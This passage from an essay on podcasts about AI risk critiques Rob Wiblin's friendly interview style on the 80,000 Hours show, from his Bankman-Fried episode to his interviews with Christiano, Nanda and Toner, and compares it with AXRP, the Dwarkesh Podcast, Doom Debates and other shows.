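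Wiblin introduced him as the largest source of funding committed to effective altruist projects, and told listeners where to apply for some of the money. The two already knew each other. In 2021 Wiblin had said that episodes with people he knew well were often audience favourites, possibly because the guests trusted him and relaxed.

A more suspicious host might have pressed Bankman-Fried at several points in the first 20 minutes. Bankman-Fried said his biggest job was probably making sure FTX didn't become a "shitshow". Wiblin agreed that this was a challenge for any large, fast-growing organisation and turned to Bankman-Fried's Senate testimony, which Wiblin had skimmed and thought was pretty good. Bankman-Fried also described founding FTX when he already had a successful trading firm, Alameda. Wiblin asked if he had worked out the expected value of the move, but didn't ask at that point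 about the conflict of interest in controlling both an exchange and a trading firm.

Wiblin raised doubts about whether Bankman-Fried would really give his fortune away. Bankman-Fried said he had donated between $50 million and $100 million so far and suggested checking again in a year. Wiblin then said he didn't doubt it himself, because Bankman-Fried had no interest in fast cars or yachts. That reason addressed only the risk that Bankman-Fried would spend the money on himself, not the risk that the money wasn't there. When Wiblin asked about the chance that he would end up giving less than $1 billion, Bankman-Fried put it below 10% and said "something real bad" would have to happen, but Wiblin didn't ask what that might be.

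Wiblin made part of the argument about risk himself. He said it would be madness to stake $10 billion on an equal chance of $20 billion or nothing for personal benefit, but "not so crazy" for a donor. The average result is the same $10 billion, and he thought that, at the scale of one person's wealth, giving more hardly reduces the good each dollar does.

Such bets become a problem when a donor keeps taking them. After five, the average outcome is still $10 billion, but the donor has a 1 in 32 chance of ending up with $320 billion and a 31 in 32 chance of ending up with nothing. If the donor is also a movement's biggest funder, losing the first $10 billion could do more harm than gaining another $10 billion would do good. The example also assumes that the donor can lose only his own money, but FTX had customers whose money could be lost too.

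Wiblin recorded a new introduction to the episode on 1 December. According to 80,000 Hours (2022), he also published clarifications of his views on risk aversion and diminishing returns and acknowledged weaknesses in how the episode had discussed them.

A hostile interviewer could plausibly have got Bankman-Fried to talk about the conflict of interest, or made him look evasive about who supervised him. Such an interviewer would have been much less likely to uncover the fraud, because Bankman-Fried had every reason to lie and the host had no documents to check his answers against. Other podcasts also interviewed him that year. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, recorded in January, the economist Tyler Cowen challenged his utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. After the collapse, Pushkin's *Sam Bankman-Fried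 Revisited* (2022) replayed an interview from May, while its makers tried to make sense of everything he had told them.

But Wiblin could have done better without uncovering a fraud. He vouched for his guest when he could have asked the sceptics' question and left the answer to the audience, as he says he usually does.

### Candour and protection

Bergman contrasted Wiblin with most journalists, who take someone famous and grill them. Wiblin first looks for someone worth hearing, so he can be friendlier in the interview. This works only if he chooses well. Bankman-Fried was a bad choice, and the friendly interview made the mistake worse by lending him the show's credibility.

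Wiblin accepts that there is good reason to ask very powerful people hard questions, at least sometimes. But he thinks even Joe Biden, then the US president, might reveal more in a friendly interview that his staff could edit. If Biden expected a difficult interview, he would refuse it or give evasive answers. Wiblin argued that it would be better to accept that Biden won't discuss one subject and learn something about another.

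Letting guests rule out a subject is reasonable when it is a side issue, but with powerful people it is often the subject the public most needs to hear about. Even an evasive answer is informative, because listeners can hear that the guest won't say, for example, who supervises him. If he can cut the exchange afterwards, listeners don't learn that Wiblin asked.

Joseph and Shah are better examples for Wiblin's side. Joseph admitted that part of him had found it "kind of silly" to run the full set of safety tests on a model he was confident wasn't catastrophically dangerous. Shah said he trusted Google's public statements more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and that he would refuse some requests from the safety community. Company spokespeople don't usually talk like that. But both men may just be frank, and Shah stressed that he was speaking only for himself. He had also sent Wiblin notes in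 the week of the recording, so at least some of his frankness was planned. Measuring how much guest review adds or removes would require comparing the raw recordings with what the show published.

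## How the show compares with other podcasts on AI risk

Many of Wiblin's guests have also given long interviews on other podcasts about AI. Comparing those interviews with his helps to distinguish what his questioning drew out from what the guests would have said anyway.

### Five other shows

AXRP, short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is the most academic of them. Daniel Filan launched it in December 2020 to talk to researchers about their papers, why they wrote them and how the work might reduce the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. He and his second guest, Rohin Shah, discussed how a machine can learn people's biases. Wiblin spent much of his own interview with Shah on whether the public should trust Google DeepMind.

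Dwarkesh Patel covers a wider range of topics on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In autumn 2026, he released an interview on the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas two weeks after one on AI agents and alignment. In a 2024 progress update on the podcast, Patel said he chose guests by whether he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparing for them. By March 2026, he was preparing for about a week. In *How I prep for interviews*, Patel (2026) describes making flashcards and sometimes programming an algorithm himself before interviewing an AI researcher.

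The Cognitive Revolution is closer to the industry. Torenberg and Nathan Labenz describe it as interviews with the builders at the edge of AI, and Labenz does most of the interviews on safety. He brings back guests he likes, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, whose complaints Wiblin put to Shah. Mowshowitz made his tenth appearance in *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* (2025), which runs for more than three hours.

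Gus Docker hosts the Future of Life Institute Podcast. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest AI models. Like Wiblin, Docker works for an organisation that has its own views on AI, and he doesn't have to sell advertising.

Liron Shapira, a software engineer and startup founder, started Doom Debates in 2024. He wants to lower "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction, by getting more people to argue about it in public. The show costs about $150,000 a year to produce, not counting Shapira's unpaid time. Shapira wrote in *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* that viewers have given more than $200,000, including $150,000 from one viewer. The show gets over 20,000 viewing hours a month on YouTube, a little under half of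 what 80,000 Hours was getting on all platforms in mid-2025.

| Show | Typical length | Transcripts | Funding | Intended audience | How the host handles disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | Median 2h 20m | Yes, edited and with links | Philanthropy | People whose work could affect how AI turns out | Objects, hears the answer and usually moves on |
| AXRP | Often two hours or more | Yes | Listener donations | People who follow safety research | Asks what a claim means and why anyone should believe it |
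| Dwarkesh Podcast | 1h 16m to 2h 37m in spring 2026 | Yes | Mainly advertising | Curious people who don't mind technical talk | Invites a claim, then pushes back |
| The Cognitive Revolution | About 1½ hours, sometimes over three | Yes | Sponsors | People who build or closely follow AI | Mostly explores the guest's view |
| Future of Life Institute Podcast | Mostly one to two hours | Yes | The institute | People worried about large risks | Mostly asks for clarification |
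| Doom Debates | Median 1h 17m | For many episodes | Viewer donations | The general public | Argues openly |

Shapira's method differs most from Wiblin's. In *Richard Hanania vs. Liron Shapira*, he asks the political commentator Richard Hanania for his P(doom) less than four minutes in. He then tries to find where Hanania gets off the "doom train", Shapira's name for the series of claims leading to the conclusion that AI will probably kill everyone. This reaches the crux of a disagreement quickly, and listeners know throughout what both men think. It suits a guest who has come to argue about the conclusion, but it would leave much of what a specialist like Shah knows unused.

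Arguing doesn't often change the guest's mind either. One chapter of a joint episode that Shapira recorded with other podcasters is called "Why guests never change their minds (and the one who did)". This fits Wiblin's experience that guests tend to repeat themselves when pressed. But arguing might change the host's mind. In November 2026, Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that three months of debating people, on and off the show, had greatly changed his view of how far away superintelligence is.

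### Three interviews with Paul Christiano

Wiblin, Filan and Patel have each interviewed Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI alignment, at length. He defines alignment as building AI systems that try to do what people want. Christiano was working at OpenAI when Wiblin interviewed him in 2018. He had moved to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, by the time he spoke to Filan in 2021, and he was running it when Patel interviewed him in 2023.

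Wiblin's interview was almost four hours long. Harris had liked the first session so much that they recorded another 90 minutes. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Wiblin began by asking what the problem of AI safety is and why Christiano had decided to work on it. He then asked what Christiano did at OpenAI all day, how he had formed his views, whether an arms race was the main cause of the danger and how much attention people were paying to it.

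A newcomer could follow all of this. Wiblin said he started with strategy partly because he understood it better than the technical side and "didn't want to be floundering right off the bat". Few interviewers would admit that, and it helps listeners judge how far to rely on his grasp of the later parts.

Filan also started with the basics, but was much more precise about them. Filan (2021) read out a definition of existential risk and asked if Christiano used the same one. Christiano said that failing to align AI made the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Filan asked whether that was the damage if alignment failed, or an average that allowed for the chance of success. Christiano said it was the average, and that he thought the loss would be close to 100% if alignment failed as badly as possible.

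Without that question, a listener could easily have thought Christiano expected misaligned AI to be a moderate nuisance, though a 20% expected loss can mean a one-in-five chance of losing nearly everything.

When Christiano mentioned alignment, Filan likewise asked what it was. When Christiano described AI systems working against human interests, Filan asked how this was worse than having a really bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair, except that there would be ten bad employees for every human. When Christiano said AI would soon do most of the world's thinking, Filan asked whether "soon" meant 10, 100 or 1,000 years, and why a sceptic should believe it. Christiano gave rough probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years, which anyone could compare with what he said later.

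In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel skipped the introduction to the problem, so a listener who didn't already know why AGI might be dangerous had to work it out along the way. He asked for a concrete picture of a good world after AGI, including its economy and politics. He said he had put the question to three other prominent people in AI and expected an unsatisfying answer.

Patel also pressed Christiano on when people should be ready to hand the future over to AI, pointing out that Christiano sat on the trust that would choose most of Anthropic's board. Christiano replied that Anthropic shouldn't make that decision alone, and admitted that he hadn't answered the full question. Patel said he wasn't asking about the process and repeated the question. Christiano then said that a century would probably be too soon, and that he would want people to spend much longer talking,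 raising children and living with the technology first.

Patel raised the sharpest objection in any of the three openings when he said that reading and rewriting the minds of AI systems would be "beyond totalitarian" if people did it to other humans. Christiano answered that alignment research would help people find out whether their AI systems resented them, which was worth knowing for moral and safety reasons. Patel complained that this answer was mostly about avoiding a revolt. Christiano then went further and said that if AI systems could no longer be thought of as tools, companies shouldn't be building lots of them to make money.

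Two of the five questions Wiblin asked after his first followed up on something Christiano had just said, compared with four of Filan's five and all five of Patel's. This is a rough count from edited conversations, and Wiblin had hours left to go deeper. He later asked Christiano for the best arguments against worrying about AI at all. Still, his opening surveys the subject, while Filan checks each step of an argument and Patel stays on one hard question for more than 20 minutes.

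Some of the difference comes from when the interviews took place. The company safety policies that Patel discussed in 2023 didn't exist in 2018. By 2023, Christiano had also explained the basics on other shows several times, so Patel could reasonably leave them out.

Wiblin did much the same when he had Christiano back on the show in 2019. In his introduction, according to a transcript on Hugging Face, he warned that the episode was heavy on jargon and that this would get harder to avoid as the show returned to old topics. He had also planned to spend half an hour on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, but realised afterwards that they would have needed an hour just to outline the problems. He called the result "more or less a trainwreck" and released it separately as an outtake. Filan has more room for technical topics like this and lists a whole episode on program equilibrium,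 which is about how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate.

In his second interview with Christiano, Wiblin also brings in disagreement from another guest. In a passage that Rob Bensinger posted on the forum LessWrong, Wiblin summarises the views of Pushmeet Kohli, a DeepMind researcher he had interviewed a few months earlier, and puts them to Christiano. Kohli thought that alignment problems come up throughout the development of machine learning systems. Filan and Patel could do this too, but it comes naturally to a host with many past interviews, and it lets Wiblin easily raise an objection without having to defend it himself.

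### Neel Nanda and Helen Toner

The contrast with Filan is less clear in the case of Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what is going on inside AI models. When Filan (2023) interviewed him, Nanda was an independent researcher about to join DeepMind. Filan had three of Nanda's papers to discuss, but he first checked that Nanda considered himself a mechanistic interpretability researcher, then asked a question as simple as any Wiblin asked Christiano: "So what is this mechanistic interpretability thing?"

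By September 2025, Nanda was running DeepMind's interpretability team and had become less hopeful about the field. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, Wiblin asked him to imagine AGI arriving around 2030, with everyone in a terrible rush, and say how interpretability would help. Wiblin had already told listeners in his introduction that Nanda thought people might rely on interpretability too much. To answer the question, Nanda has to connect his research to a decision somebody may have to make. Filan's method is better for finding out whether a particular experiment supports its conclusion.

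But these interviews were two and a half years apart, and Nanda had changed his mind in between. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, allows a closer comparison because she spoke to both Labenz and Wiblin in the same year. Metacast's *Helen Toner* (2025) lists her Cognitive Revolution episode as an hour and a half long and dates it to April. Wiblin's interview, recorded in September, lasted more than two and a quarter hours.

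In The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, Labenz asked Toner about her time on OpenAI's board, and she said reports that a supposed breakthrough called Q* had influenced the board's decision were "totally false". They also discussed her idea of an adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI ability and its spread. According to the chapter list, they then discussed regulation and competition with China, and the last two topics before the sign-off were military.

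Wiblin also covered China, opening the episode with a clip in which Toner describes a reported deal to send hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. American companies argue that if they don't sell the chips, China will. "But China can't even make the chips!" Wiblin says in the 80,000 Hours transcript, and Toner replies, "Exactly, exactly." This was an exaggeration, since China does make AI chips, though not nearly enough to match that offer. Wiblin was supporting his guest's argument when he could have asked how many chips China can make.

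Wiblin spent part of the end of the interview on Toner's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre in Washington. The chapters listed in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of rob wiblin* include what CSET can add to policymaking, where Washington is short of talent, what evidence could settle how worried people should be about AI and, last, "Is CSET hiring?" Toner's job partly explains this. Labenz had introduced her as CSET's director of strategy, but when she spoke to Wiblin she was its interim executive director, which made her a better person to ask about vacancies.

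### Advice at the end

Wiblin has included this kind of advice from early on. In his 2018 interview with Christiano, he told listeners at the start that the two would discuss how listeners could help, and recommended a new article on the careers that 80,000 Hours considered most valuable. The show notes linked to vacancies at Ought, a research nonprofit. 80,000 Hours also called the interview the top resource Wiblin would give to people who wanted to influence the development of AI. Patel's interview with Christiano, by contrast, ends with a chapter about investing in chip companies.

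Other shows also tell people how to get involved. Patel's notes for the Christiano episode included an advertisement for 22 Open Philanthropy jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. According to its chapter list, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Goodfire, an interpretability company, spends about 20 minutes near the end on hiring and how to enter the field. Labenz's long conversation with Mowshowitz ends with "Closing Action Items".

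Wiblin's career advice is unusual mainly because he has given it so regularly and because an organisation supports it. A listener who hears that Washington needs more people with technical knowledge can go to the 80,000 Hours job board, read about the career and apply to talk to an adviser. For a listener who hears a company interviewed about its vacancies, the obvious next step is to apply to that company. 80,000 Hours has its own view of which jobs matter, though, and someone who doesn't share it will get less from the advice.

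### Who might prefer another show

Patel thinks many hosts explain too much. In his 2024 update, he called it "annoying and patronizing" to stop a guest and go back over something for the audience. He had expected a very technical conversation with two AI researcher friends to be unpopular, but it went viral and did better than his previous two episodes, both with famous chief executives. One reader, who didn't have time to stop and look things up, disagreed with him about explanations and liked hearing experts describe the basics.

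They may both be right about different listeners. Someone who already works on alignment doesn't need Christiano to define it and may learn more from Filan, while someone deciding whether to work on it probably needs the definition. HugoB, the fan who wanted Wiblin's episodes cut to 90 minutes, particularly liked the format of Clearer Thinking. Its host, Spencer Greenberg, explains in a list of its episodes that he asks each guest to bring four or five ideas and discusses them instead of conducting an interview. This limits the time spent on each idea, but it also gives the host much less control over the subject.

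In the comments on Hutchinson's post about changes to the show, somebody asked whether other podcasts could replace its older, non-AI episodes. One listener said no, because Patel sometimes covered the same subjects but concentrated on AI, EconTalk was shorter and getting less interesting, and The Jolly Swagman had similar guests but worse questions than Wiblin's. This is only one opinion, but the listener had tried the alternatives.

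Another commenter wanted the show to invite people who doubt that today's language models will lead to AGI, and suggested Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning whom Patel has already interviewed. Wiblin can't get the objections Sutton would make from guests who broadly share Wiblin's outlook, however well he presses them. The team has considered adding debates, which might help if it invites such skeptics.

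Wiblin argued that a less interesting show can still be influential and gave the AI Policy Podcast as an example, though he offered no evidence of its influence. AXRP could be another example. If an episode helps ten researchers choose better experiments, it may do more good than a livelier one heard by thousands, but download figures wouldn't reflect that.
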